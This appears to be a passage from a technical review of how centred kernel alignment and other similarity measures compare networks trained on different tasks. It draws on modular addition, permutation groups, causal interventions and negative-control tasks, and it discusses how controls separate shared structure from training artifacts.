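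### Changing only the labels

All three studies changed the inputs as well as the correct outputs when they changed the task. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) instead kept the inputs identical in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They made 800,000 images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit, then varied which of these features a network had to report. Their image classifiers were larger than the networks considered here.

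CKA was lowest when one network classified the shape and the other the digit, higher when each classified two features with one in common, and highest when both classified all three. The images never changed, so the labels must have caused the difference. But the number of classes per task also rose, from 8 or 10 to 80 or 100 and then to 800, so some of the increase could come from more detailed labels rather than from overlap between the tasks.

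Li and colleagues also found that when the task stayed the same, networks that shared more training examples usually had higher CKA. Training two networks on the same examples may therefore make them look more alike than their tasks alone would, which is another reason to give each network its own random sample.

### Why cities score 0.85 and permutations 0.29

The city networks scored far higher than the permutation networks, although both experiments compared transformers with no task in common. The most likely reason is that every question about the cities depends on the same two hidden variables, the coordinates. No similarly small set of variables summarizes a permutation of 30 numbers, and its descents, fixed points and cycles depend on different aspects of the order. Two city tasks can therefore determine most of the information required for any other city task, while four permutation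 properties still leave most of the permutation undetermined.

The same reasoning may explain why some companion tasks helped and others didn't. The network could learn crossing alongside any other city task because it learns about location from all of them. Addition benefited from only some operations, and Meng and colleagues found a similar limit for integers. After training on eight tasks that included adding 1, their transformers learned to subtract 1 from a number with 72% accuracy from 20 examples. Without the adding task, accuracy was 17%.

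Park found the highest similarity, but the evidence that it is due to the map comes partly from a network that failed to train. Meng and colleagues controlled best for ordinary artifacts, but their raw scores were low, and the correct transformation also made the answers match. Both and colleagues showed that structure from one task can help with another, but did not measure CKA between networks trained on different tasks.

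Taken together, these studies suggest that real convergence is likely for tasks that share a few hidden variables, and much less certain for tasks that share only an input format. None of the studies varied the number of hidden variables while keeping the number of tasks fixed. If the multitask argument is right, CKA should fall in a synthetic world where each task depends on a few variables from a larger set and that set grows, even if the tokens, sequence length and loss stay the same.

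## Does a shared geometry mean a shared computation?

A shared geometry does not reliably mean a shared computation. Networks that add numbers in the same way can have a CKA score near 0, and networks with the same number embeddings may process them differently. The clearest examples come from modular addition, because researchers have worked out in detail how small networks perform it. Intervening on a network's activity gives better evidence about its computation than a similarity score does, though it can also mislead.

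### Adding numbers by rotation

A network can add modulo p by placing the numbers around a circle. With frequency k, the number t is at an angle of 360° × kt/p. Adding the angles of a and b gives the angle of a + b, which is also the angle of a + b modulo p because full turns don't change the position on the circle. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest for the correct answer.

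For example, two networks could add modulo 5 with different frequencies:

| Number | Network A, frequency 1 | Network B, frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 1 | 72° | 144° |
| 2 | 144° | 288° |
| 3 | 216° | 72° |
| 4 | 288° | 216° |

Both networks use the same algorithm. To add 3 and 4, network A adds 216° and 288°, which gives a full turn plus 144°, its position for 2. Network B adds 72° and 216°, which gives 288°, its own position for 2.

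Their CKA is exactly 0, as it was for the earlier circles with different step sizes. In network A, the inner product between two embeddings is 0.31 for numbers one step apart (counting 4 and 0 as neighbours) and −0.81 for numbers two steps apart. In network B, these values are swapped. Each number's inner product with itself is 1, so each row of the two Gram matrices contributes 1 + 4 × (0.31 × −0.81) = 0 to the numerator of CKA. If we shuffled the rows, the score would average 0.5, so the two networks look less alike than chance would predict.

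Real networks usually combine several circles. Suppose one network adds modulo 113 with frequencies 16, 30 and 56, and another with 11, 12 and 18, all equally strong. Their CKA is again 0. If they shared one frequency, it would be 1/3. There are 56 frequencies for this modulus, so two networks that each used three at random would score 3/56 on average, or about 0.05. Shuffling the rows gives the same average, so such networks score no higher than chance on average, although they all add in the same way.

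A researcher can sometimes reveal the match by changing which inputs are paired across the two networks, as Meng and colleagues did with permutations. Multiplying every number by the same constant preserves addition, because m(a + b) = ma + mb. In the modulo 5 example, giving t to network A and 3t to network B raises CKA from 0 to 1. In the modulo 113 example, giving 22t to the second network lines up two of its three circles and raises CKA to 2/3. Some constant will always line up at least one circle, so a researcher who tries every constant needs a baseline that accounts for the search.

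### Why networks use different frequencies

One circle is enough in principle, but the correct answer then scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong answer. Modulo 113, the gap is 0.0015 with a single frequency and 0.64 with frequencies 16, 30 and 56. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proves that the number of random frequencies needed for a good gap grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

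Many combinations of frequencies work about equally well, so the starting weights influence which ones a network keeps. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on modular addition and found that only three to five circles, each with its own frequency, survived training. They repeatedly trained from the same starting embeddings while varying the other weights and the training data. The stronger a frequency was in the starting embeddings, the more often it survived (correlation 0.85). When they strengthened one frequency well above the others before training, it survived nearly every time.

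This is another reason to use different starting weights when comparing tasks. A network trained on sums and one trained on differences could both use circles because circles suit both tasks, which would be shared structure. But they might use the same circles only because they started from the same embeddings, which would be a training artifact.

Wide networks may use every frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports a network whose 512 neurons each learned one frequency and together covered all 11 available. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes a similar result for addition modulo 15 with 1,024 neurons. If two networks use all frequencies equally, the representations of the numbers in each network are all equally far apart, so the networks' CKA is 1. CKA therefore depends heavily on how many frequencies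 the networks use, even when the algorithm is the same.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) measured CKA in the first hidden layer of networks trained on addition modulo 31. Networks that differed only in their starting weights scored 0.57. The researchers then changed the training procedure so that every neuron received an equally large learning signal. This increased the effective number of neurons in use from about 154 to 254 out of 256, and the score between networks with different starting weights rose to 0.74. Networks trained with different procedures scored 0.69, between those two scores.

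Sager and colleagues also checked that the algorithm had stayed the same. They fitted the cosine formula to each network's outputs on the training examples, and the fitted formula alone gave the correct answer for every held-out example. The formula explained only 57% of the variance in the original networks' outputs and 42% in the modified networks' outputs. The unexplained part of the original networks' outputs had a correlation of only 0.235 between seeds, which is little evidence of a second common algorithm.

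Even the 0.57 is hard to interpret. The earlier formula for random layers gives a score of about 0.81 for two untrained layers of this width, before the nonlinearity. Training probably made these networks' representations less similar, even though it led the networks to the same algorithm.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks with the same kind of circular embeddings can use different algorithms. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Some used normal attention, while others gave every position the same fixed weight.

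The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, adds the angles of the two numbers. This requires multiplying coordinates, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Zhong and colleagues argue that attention can do the multiplication.

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two numbers' embeddings. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8, on the opposite side. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The network can find the answer by identifying that line, using absolute values rather than multiplication.

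The averaging fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The Pizza formula therefore has an extra factor that depends on the difference between the inputs:

| Algorithm | Score for answer c |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Pizza | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| × cos(w(a + b − c)) |

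Here w is 2πk/p. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. This network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with only its strongest circle and 91.4% with three, while a network with normal attention answered all of them correctly with three. Different circles fail on different pairs of numbers, so using several corrects many of the errors.

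If a Clock network and a Pizza network used the same frequencies with the same strengths, the CKA between their number embeddings would be 1. Zhong and colleagues instead distinguished them by their outputs, using a measure called distance irrelevance, which is low when the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs. It was 0.17 for their example Pizza network and 0.85 for their example Clock network. When they gradually varied how much of the normal attention a network kept across training runs, the learned algorithm switched fairly sharply from one to the other.

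Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clearly circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. In networks trained on text, a periodic pattern is also weak evidence of modular arithmetic, because token frequency alone can produce one.

### Are they variants of one algorithm?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. It examines the first layer after attention, where the two should differ. The researchers grouped neurons by frequency and analyzed each group as a whole, including in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, two principal components explained more than 99% of a group's variance, and the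 inputs formed a filled disc. Adding two points on a circle produces such a disc, so the supposed Clock appeared to have the Pizza's geometry.

In hundreds of trained networks, they then recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most strongly. In both kinds of transformer, the two numbers were usually close together on the circle, which means activity depended on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues had treated this dependence as the distinguishing feature of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

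Networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of combined formed a torus, the surface of a ring. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place the torus in the same family as the disc, because a linear projection of the torus gives the disc. CKA scores vary within this family. A disc and a torus with the same frequency would score 1/√2, or about 0.71, while two discs with different frequencies would score 0.

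McCracken and colleagues propose a more abstract common algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Using the theorem, one can split a calculation modulo 91 into calculations modulo 7 and modulo 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In their account, each group of neurons similarly narrows the answer to a set of numbers close together on its circle, and combining several circles leaves one answer. This works even when the modulus is prime, because the sets need only be approximate. They found this pattern in transformers of both kinds and in networks without attention.

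The evidence for a common geometry in the first layer is strong, but the outputs of the two published networks differ in how much they depend on the distance between the inputs. The networks can be said to use one algorithm or two, depending on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. A claim that networks share an algorithm should therefore specify which steps they share.

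In the checks by Sager and colleagues, the networks had a distance irrelevance of at least 0.97, which rules out the Pizza but does not make them Clocks. The networks received the two numbers side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that such networks form a torus and respond about equally strongly to all pairs.

### From modular addition to other groups

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Permutations also form a group, since applying two reorderings in sequence gives another reordering. Chughtai and colleagues used groups to test universality, training networks on seven of them with four seeds for each group and architecture.

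The proposed algorithm represents each group element as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. For modular addition, these are rotation matrices, with one set for each frequency. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Most groups have several suitable sets of matrices, which play the same role as the different frequencies in modular addition.

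Both the choice of matrices and the number of sets varied between seeds. Among 50 networks trained to combine permutations of five items, two sets were most common, and the networks did not consistently use the smallest matrices. Chughtai and colleagues took these results as evidence for the weak form of universality but against the strong one.

They also found that the part of the hidden layer that produces the answer can account for little of the layer's variance. In one network's main group of neurons, the matrix for the combined permutation accounted for only 11% of the variance, while the matrices for the two inputs accounted for 77%. Removing the combined permutation's matrix increased the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the directions for the two inputs at the same stage did not change the loss. CKA on this layer would therefore mostly compare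 how two networks store their inputs.

The proposed algorithm left the question open. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later trained networks on permutations under identical conditions and found that the networks relied on cosets, which are non-overlapping, equal-sized blocks of group elements. McCracken and colleagues consider this compatible with their account because their approximate sets generalise cosets. They only conjecture that one abstract algorithm covers all groups.

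### Different solutions and irrelevant activity

Networks trained from different seeds may also agree because the training method favors one solution, even if the task allows others. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) tested this in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, using recurrent networks of 128 neurons. One task was to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three channels was up or down. Normally trained networks store each of the eight combinations as a stable state, to which their activity returns after a small disturbance.

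Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 normal networks per task, varying the random seed and the size of the starting weights, and all of them found essentially the same solution. They then trained new networks and penalized them whenever a linear map could predict a normal network's activity from the new network's. The penalty ignored the part of the activity that the output layer reads, since any successful network needs that part.

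The penalised networks still learned the tasks, but they stored information in oscillating activity instead of stable states. They usually performed somewhat worse than normal networks under the training conditions, though some did better with more noise. Because the tasks do not require stable states, the normal networks' shared use of them is partly a training artifact, as defined here.

Qian and Pehlevan did not use CKA for the penalty because a network can lower its CKA without changing its solution. It only has to add strong activity that has nothing to do with the task. Suppose two networks store the same two variables, each with variance 1, and one of them also has independent noise of variance v in 126 other directions. With many inputs, their CKA is

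CKA ≈ 1 / √(1 + 63v²)

The score is 0.78 when v = 0.1 and about 0.13 when v = 1. A linear map from the noisy network still predicts the other network perfectly, because the map can ignore the noise. Prediction in the opposite direction fails because the noise is unpredictable. Comparing both directions can therefore show that one network contains everything the other does, plus something else.

### Finding the part a network uses

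Similarity scores include all activity, whether or not the network uses it. A researcher can test directly whether the network uses a set of directions in its hidden states by removing them. The directions are necessary if accuracy falls to chance, and they are sufficient if accuracy holds when the researcher removes everything else instead.

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for small subspaces, or cores, that pass both tests. The method finds directions in which the hidden states vary a lot and to which the output is sensitive. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers with different seeds on sequences from a four-token Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each network had 64-dimensional hidden states, and in each one a three-dimensional core was both necessary and sufficient.

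The three cores were nearly perpendicular to each other, but canonical correlation analysis, which ignores any invertible linear map, gave an average correlation near 0.99. The difference in direction is not very surprising, because separately trained networks do not share coordinates and unrelated three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. CKA also ignores rotations, so these networks are not an example of low CKA with a common core.

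The task probably also guarantees much of the agreement. Four tokens in general position span three dimensions after centering. Any two networks whose cores depend only on the current token and separate all four would therefore have a canonical correlation of 1. Schiffman also found that the cores' dynamics matched those of the Markov chain, but storing the current token would produce this match too. The intervention shows that the networks use this information, but not that they compute it in the same way.

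The results for modular addition are more informative because the networks could have differed. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53, and each developed a core that rotates when one of the inputs increases by 1. The seeds differed in which frequencies they used and how many. With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions and came to use nearly all 26 frequencies. According to Schiffman, this happens because spreading the same computation over more circles requires smaller weights in total. If the embeddings change in the same way, CKA between seeds would rise towards 1 during this period without any change in the algorithm.

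### Transplanting activity between tasks

A transplant tests whether activity from one task can serve a function in another. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, ran this test within Qwen2.5-7B, a language model far larger than the networks considered here. They asked it to move one or two steps forwards or backwards through cycles such as weekdays, months and musical notes. For each of seven kinds of cycle, they found a circular arrangement of the items and a small set of neurons in one layer that was sufficient for the task in their initial tests. The median overlap between these sets of neurons was only 12%.

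They then ran prompts from one task, switched off the neurons found for another, and filled those neurons with activity recorded on that other task. For example, they might fill the weekday neurons with activity from a weekday question while the model answered a question about months. They measured how much of the lost preference for the correct answer came back.

Recorded activity from a question with the same shift restored 0.65 more of the loss than activity from a question with a different shift (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.84). Both came from the same neurons and the same circular task, so a similar geometry was not enough without a matching shift.

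The result is weaker evidence on whether the tasks use each other's circles. One other control used activity from the opposite side of the cycle, and another used a random set of neurons. The average advantage over all three controls was 0.25. If both averages cover the same comparisons, matched activity beat these two controls by only about 0.05 on average. The transplanted activity may therefore have mainly carried the size and direction of the shift, which depended little on the starting item.

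Desai and Pendharkar also tried a finer comparison, estimating how each set of neurons moved points around its circle, but the similarity of these movements had almost no correlation with transplant success (0.03). Their estimates may have been too noisy, or the important differences may lie outside the two-dimensional circle. Only three of the seven sets still met the original sufficiency standard on new prompts, and a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, provided too few usable comparisons for a separate test.

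### How interventions can mislead

Removing a subspace may have little effect because the network has a backup. In Schiffman's modular addition networks, the number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same during extended training, while the number that had to be removed to break the network grew considerably. Schiffman found a similar problem in six language models that had to work out who received a drink in a sentence about two people. Flipping a core at the last token reversed the answer, but removing that core left most of the behaviour intact. Performance fell towards chance only after Schiffman also removed a core at an earlier token.

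Removing a subspace can also exaggerate its importance. In one of Sager and colleagues' experiments, 20 to 50 neurons were active for every input and added a constant to the network's outputs. Setting them to zero seemed to have a large effect, but replacing their activity with its average changed accuracy by at most 0.003. Accuracy therefore depended on the constant and hardly at all on the variation in the neurons' activity.

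Interventions are also more informative in some layers than others. Any successful network must contain the answer in some form close to the output, so a small subspace there can be necessary and sufficient whether the network used a Clock, a Pizza or a memorised table. Interventions in earlier layers reveal more about the intermediate steps. The linear networks discussed earlier show that a network can change its hidden geometry without changing its outputs, so a successful intervention in one network does not establish what the corresponding subspace looks like in another.

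Transplants between separately trained networks need a map from one network's activity to the other's, and a flexible map could do part of the computation itself. Schiffman guarded against this in the language models by fitting one map on ordinary activity and comparing it with another fitted on shuffled pairs. The relation between the earlier and later cores in one model predicted 60% of the later core's response in a second model, while the second model's own relation predicted 77%. With the shuffled pairs, the prediction fell to 0%.

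Faster learning of a new task is a less direct test of shared computation. Sager and colleagues found that addition networks with fewer active neurons learned subtraction about twice as fast as those with more. Both groups used the same addition algorithm, and the faster group learned faster mainly because it had more unused neurons available.

None of these studies transplanted activity between small networks trained separately on different tasks. Networks trained on addition and subtraction modulo 113 would be a good first test. A researcher could use some of the numbers to fit a linear map from the addition network's embeddings to the subtraction network's, then replace the subtraction network's embeddings of the remaining numbers with mapped ones. If the subtraction network still answered correctly, but failed with a map fitted on shuffled numbers, that would show that the two networks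 store numbers in a compatible form. Their later layers could still process those numbers differently.

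## Which controls tell shared structure from a shared artifact?

No single control separates shared structure from every training artifact. The most general one is a negative-control task, which keeps the tokens, positions and answer frequencies of a real task but replaces its rule with a random lookup table. If networks trained on these tables are nearly as similar to each other as networks trained on the real tasks, the rules explain little of the similarity. Most other controls are easier to run but address fewer artifacts.

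### The controls in order of cost

| Control | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Row shuffling | Chance similarity from few inputs and many dimensions | Anything tied to particular inputs, such as token frequency |
| Debiasing | Most of the same chance similarity | The same artifacts as row shuffling |
| Fixed position | Differences between early and late positions | Frequency, input similarity and the loss |
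| Regression on frequency | Similarity that follows frequency in a straight line | Nonlinear effects of frequency; may also remove structure the task needs |
| Untrained networks | Similarity from the inputs and architecture alone | Every artifact that training adds |
| Correct against wrong input transformation | Causes that are the same under both transformations, such as width, loss and starting weights | Whether the networks match in more than their answers |
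| Independent seeds | Similarity from shared starting weights | Artifacts that appear from any starting weights |
| Retraining with flattened frequencies | Answer frequency, including its nonlinear effects | Input frequency and co-occurrence |
| Random labels | Similarity that appears without any rule | Answer frequency, if the random labels do not match the real ones |
| Negative-control task | Tokens, positions, answer frequencies, loss and optimiser together | Whether memorising changed the geometry |
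| Causal transfer | Similarity in activity that the second network cannot use | Whether the later steps of the computation match |

The first six controls need no further training. The amount of compute a control needs is a poor guide to how informative it is. The transformation test only requires running existing networks on new inputs, yet it gave the clearest result in the permutation experiments. Its main limitation is that it needs two tasks linked by a known identity.

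A variant of the untrained-network control trains only the embeddings and output vectors and leaves the other weights random. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports that such networks solved four algorithmic tasks perfectly, and that their embeddings formed circles on modular addition. Because these networks have learned their task, they can't show how much similarity exists without learning. But if their embeddings are as similar across tasks as those of fully trained networks, the similarity does not depend on what the other layers learn.

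Tests of transfer need a baseline trained at the same learning rate. Meng and colleagues trained networks on 20 examples of each new permutation property. Networks that had already learned 16 other properties reached 33.59% accuracy and networks with no earlier training reached 34.28%, so the earlier training appeared useless. However, the two groups had different learning rates. When both used the same rate, the networks with earlier training did better by 11.71 percentage points at the lower rate and 2.96 at the higher one.

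### Building a negative-control task

The idea comes from research on probes. A probe that predicts a word's part of speech from a hidden state may have found grammatical information there or memorised which tag belongs to which word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random tag, drawn according to the real tags' frequencies, and trained a second probe to predict these tags. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real tags was much weaker evidence that the hidden state contained grammatical information. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents this comparison as a baseline for probes.

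To compare networks, the researcher has to train the networks themselves on the random task. Suppose the real tasks are addition and subtraction modulo 113. Each task's answers form a Latin square, a 113-by-113 table in which every number appears once in each row and once in each column. The researcher draws a random Latin square for each network and trains the network on it exactly as on the real task, with the same input format, number of examples, optimiser and weight decay. Every answer is still equally common over the full table.

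If some of the real answers occur more often than others, the researcher can shuffle the answers among the input pairs. This keeps each answer as common as before but breaks the rule, including the relation between an input and the answers it can lead to.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* that these tables work as intended. They trained small networks on part of a 97-by-97 table and tested them on the rest. In all 24 runs on random Latin squares, the networks fitted their training examples but got less than 0.14% of the remaining answers right, while guessing would get about 1%. Accuracy can fall below chance because a number already seen in the same row or column is always a wrong answer. Gu and colleagues also prove that for large random Latin squares, no method that sees only a fixed fraction of the table can reliably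 reach any fixed accuracy on the rest.

Each network should have its own table. If both networks of a pair memorised the same one, they would have learned the same task.

### When memorising changes the geometry

The control's main weakness is that its networks memorise, while the real networks may have learned a rule. Memorising can change the representational geometry, which could make the control's similarity score too low or too high.

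The score would be too low if memorising networks had less in common than other networks with the same artifacts. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, compared image classifiers trained on real and random labels and concluded that there is "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that memorised the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on unseen inputs. Comparisons of hidden states should therefore cover training and unseen inputs separately.

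The control score could be too high because memorising can spread variance over more directions. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the inner layers of several networks had a low effective rank with true labels and a much higher one with random labels. If embeddings changed in the same way, chance alone could raise the control score. With 113 tokens, the score expected by chance is 0.08 for embeddings that vary equally in 10 directions and 0.47 for those that vary equally in 100. Debiasing the scores removes most of this difference, so it is useful to compare debiased scores as well as raw ones.

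Memorising can also create geometry that the training objective does not require. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks to memorise which points of a graph were connected. The embeddings came to reflect how many steps apart two points were, even for points that had never appeared together in training.

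Each training example in a lookup table links two inputs and an answer. Two control networks trained on the same subset of input pairs might develop similar embeddings from the shared links between inputs, even though their answers are unrelated. The control should therefore match the real comparison, so if the real networks trained on the same subset, the control networks should too.

Networks trained on random labels may still learn useful features in their early layers. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) found that when training also used altered copies of each image, networks with random labels learned useful features in all but the last layers, which memorised the labels. Such features count as artifacts under the definition used here.

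Probes have a similar problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probe accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the language model was untrained, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

A second control renames the numbers but keeps the rule, so the networks don't have to rely on memorising. Gu and colleagues applied random renamings to addition modulo 97, and in all 30 runs the networks first memorised and then generalised, with a median accuracy of 100% on the answers left out of training. A researcher could train one network on ordinary addition and another on subtraction with renamed numbers, then compare the tokens by their original names. Both networks would have the same tokens and frequencies, and both would have learned a rule, but the token "5" would play a different role in each. If they scored as high on similarity as networks trained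 on addition and subtraction without renaming, the similarity would not depend on the numbers' roles in the tasks. For tasks with uneven frequencies, the researcher could swap names only between tokens that are about equally common.

### A worked case with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher compares the 128-dimensional embeddings of 113 tokens and obtains these scores. All four are invented.

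| Comparison | CKA |
|---|---|
| Networks trained on two different tasks | 0.90 |
| The same networks with shuffled rows | 0.53 |
| Networks trained on two random lookup tables | 0.84 |
| Networks trained on the same task from different seeds | 0.95 |

With only the shuffled score and the seed baseline, the two tasks would seem to lead to almost the same representation. The real score is (0.90 − 0.53)/(0.95 − 0.53), or 88%, of the way from chance to the seed baseline. However, networks without any rule to learn already score 0.84. Measured from there, the task-related part is

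(0.90 − 0.84) / (0.95 − 0.84) ≈ 0.55

So the real pair's score lies about 55% of the way up the range available above the negative control. This does not mean that the networks share 55% of their structure.

Even after correcting for the control score, CKA can overstate how much structure two tasks share, partly because it squares variances. Suppose an artifact accounts for 60% of each network's variance, a feature that both tasks need for 30%, and a private feature for 10%. Networks trained on different tasks would score (0.6² + 0.3²)/(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.98. Control networks that shared only the artifact and had the same spread of variance would score 0.78. With a seed baseline of 1, the cross-task score would be 90% of the way from the control score to the baseline, although the shared feature makes up only 30% of all variance and 75% of the variance not due to the artifact.

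The ratio is also sensitive to small errors because its denominator is small. If the control score and the seed baseline could each be off by 0.02, the ratio in the worked case could range from 0.36 to 0.73.

A third problem is that the ratio can rise because the seed baseline has fallen. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026) observed this kind of effect in a study of brain recordings, *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*. They trained networks to make different people's representations more similar, and measured agreement between people against a ceiling set by the reliability of the data. With the strongest training pressure, the gap between agreement and ceiling narrowed by 0.057 because the ceiling fell more than agreement did. The ceiling fell by 0.074, while agreement fell from 0.153 to 0.135. They report the gap only as a descriptive measure and warn that a ratio would have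 the same problem. Researchers should therefore report the four scores along with the ratio.

### Networks and tasks are the units

A row-shuffle test treats tokens as the units, so adding more tokens can make its p-value very small. It tests whether two particular networks are related. It does not show whether another pair of networks trained on the same tasks would also be similar, because the researcher has still trained only one network per task.

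Training more networks helps, but pairs that share a network are not independent. Three seeds for each of two tasks give nine cross-task pairs from six networks, so one unusual network affects three of the nine scores. Differences between seeds can be large. Notaro and colleagues attributed 57% to 69% of the variance in their measures to the seed.

A simple design is to repeat the whole experiment with new networks. Each repetition trains one pair of networks on the real tasks and one pair on new random tables, and gives a single observation, the real score minus the control score. If the differences from six repetitions are all positive, a two-sided sign test gives p = 2/2⁶, or about 0.03. This requires training 24 networks, which is usually feasible when they are small.

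These repetitions concern only one pair of tasks. A claim about related tasks in general needs many tasks, with tasks or pairs of tasks as the units of analysis. For any two properties, Meng and colleagues averaged the scores from six pairs of networks with different seeds before shuffling the property names. The extra networks therefore made each average more precise without counting as extra evidence.

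Ding, Denain and Steinhardt faced a similar problem in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). One of their tests used 100 language models, made by combining each of ten pretraining seeds with each of ten seeds for later training. They note that models with the same pretraining seed are related, so p-values that assume independence are invalid and probably too small.

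### Correcting too much

Regressing out an artifact also removes shared structure when the artifact is correlated with something the task needs. In the eight-token example from the first section, both networks store property 1 and score 0.90. Suppose both tasks need property 1, which has a correlation of 0.8 with token frequency, and the other two properties are unrelated to frequency. Regressing frequency out removes 0.8², or 64%, of property 1's variance, which lowers it from 3 to 1.08. The score falls to 1.08²/(1.08² + 1²), or 0.54, even though the similarity was entirely due to the tasks.

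In the maximum task, answer frequency and number size are perfectly correlated, so regressing out answer frequency would also remove any straight-line arrangement of the numbers from small to large.

Retraining avoids this because it changes the data instead of subtracting something from the finished representation. A network trained on data where every answer is equally common can still learn number size if it needs it. Fu and colleagues' experiments with altered number tokens relied on the same principle.

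However, making one frequency uniform can make another uneven. In the maximum task, the answer 0 comes only from the pair (0, 0), so this pair would have to make up 1/113 of the training data for the answers to be uniform. If all pairs with the same answer were equally common, 0 would then appear as an input between six and seven times as often as 112. A weighting can make both inputs and the answer uniform only if it removes every pair of unequal numbers. This is because the maximum is never smaller than either input, so it can have the same average as both only if the two inputs are always equal.

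A researcher can train on both the original data, where inputs are equally frequent but answers are not, and the reweighted data, where the reverse is true. Similarity that persists in both is harder to attribute to input frequency or answer frequency alone.

The researcher could control for position in the same way, by putting a random number of filler tokens before each permutation and retraining, rather than subtracting position means. The network could still compute each entry's place in the permutation, which it needs to count fixed points, but that place would no longer match a fixed position in the sequence. Retraining may lead to a different solution, so the retrained network needs a new seed baseline.

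### How far to trust CKA itself

All these controls can give misleading results if the similarity measure is sensitive to changes that barely affect the network's behaviour. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can change greatly while behaviour stays almost the same. They took an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to change the CKA between its layers while preserving its outputs. They could make all the layers look similar or all look different, with accuracy of about 85.4% in both cases. They also produced a grid of layer-by-layer scores in the shape of a Christmas tree.

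A few inputs can dominate a CKA score. Davari and colleagues derive the CKA between an embedding table and a copy in which some rows have moved far away. By their formula, moving just one of 113 tokens, with an embedding of average length, could lower the score to √10/112, or about 0.03, if the embeddings originally varied equally in ten directions. If the same token is very far from the others in both networks, the score instead approaches 1. A researcher can check for both effects by leaving out each token in turn and recomputing the score.

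Davari and colleagues also compared classifiers trained on real labels with untrained ones and with ones trained on random labels. CKA was high in the early layers, although the learned filters looked very different. They recommend using several measures rather than rejecting CKA, and note that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications.

Ding and colleagues had tested the measures a year earlier. They argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to other changes. In one test, they deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They then checked how many deletions it took for the altered layer to look more different from the original than a layer from another seed did.

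| Measure | Components deleted before the change stood out | Probe accuracy by then, from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |

Chance accuracy was 50%, so CKA failed to detect the loss of more than half the usable information. Canonical correlation was instead too sensitive to the seed, and gave the same layer in two networks with different seeds a lower similarity score than distant layers within one network. Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one table to best fit the other and measures the remaining distance, was the most consistent across the tests.

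Procrustes is less dominated by large variances than CKA. In the eight-token example, the corresponding similarity is 24/32, or 0.75, which is the share of variance the two networks have in common. Procrustes still needs a shuffled baseline, because Gröger and colleagues found that its similarity also rises by chance as width increases.

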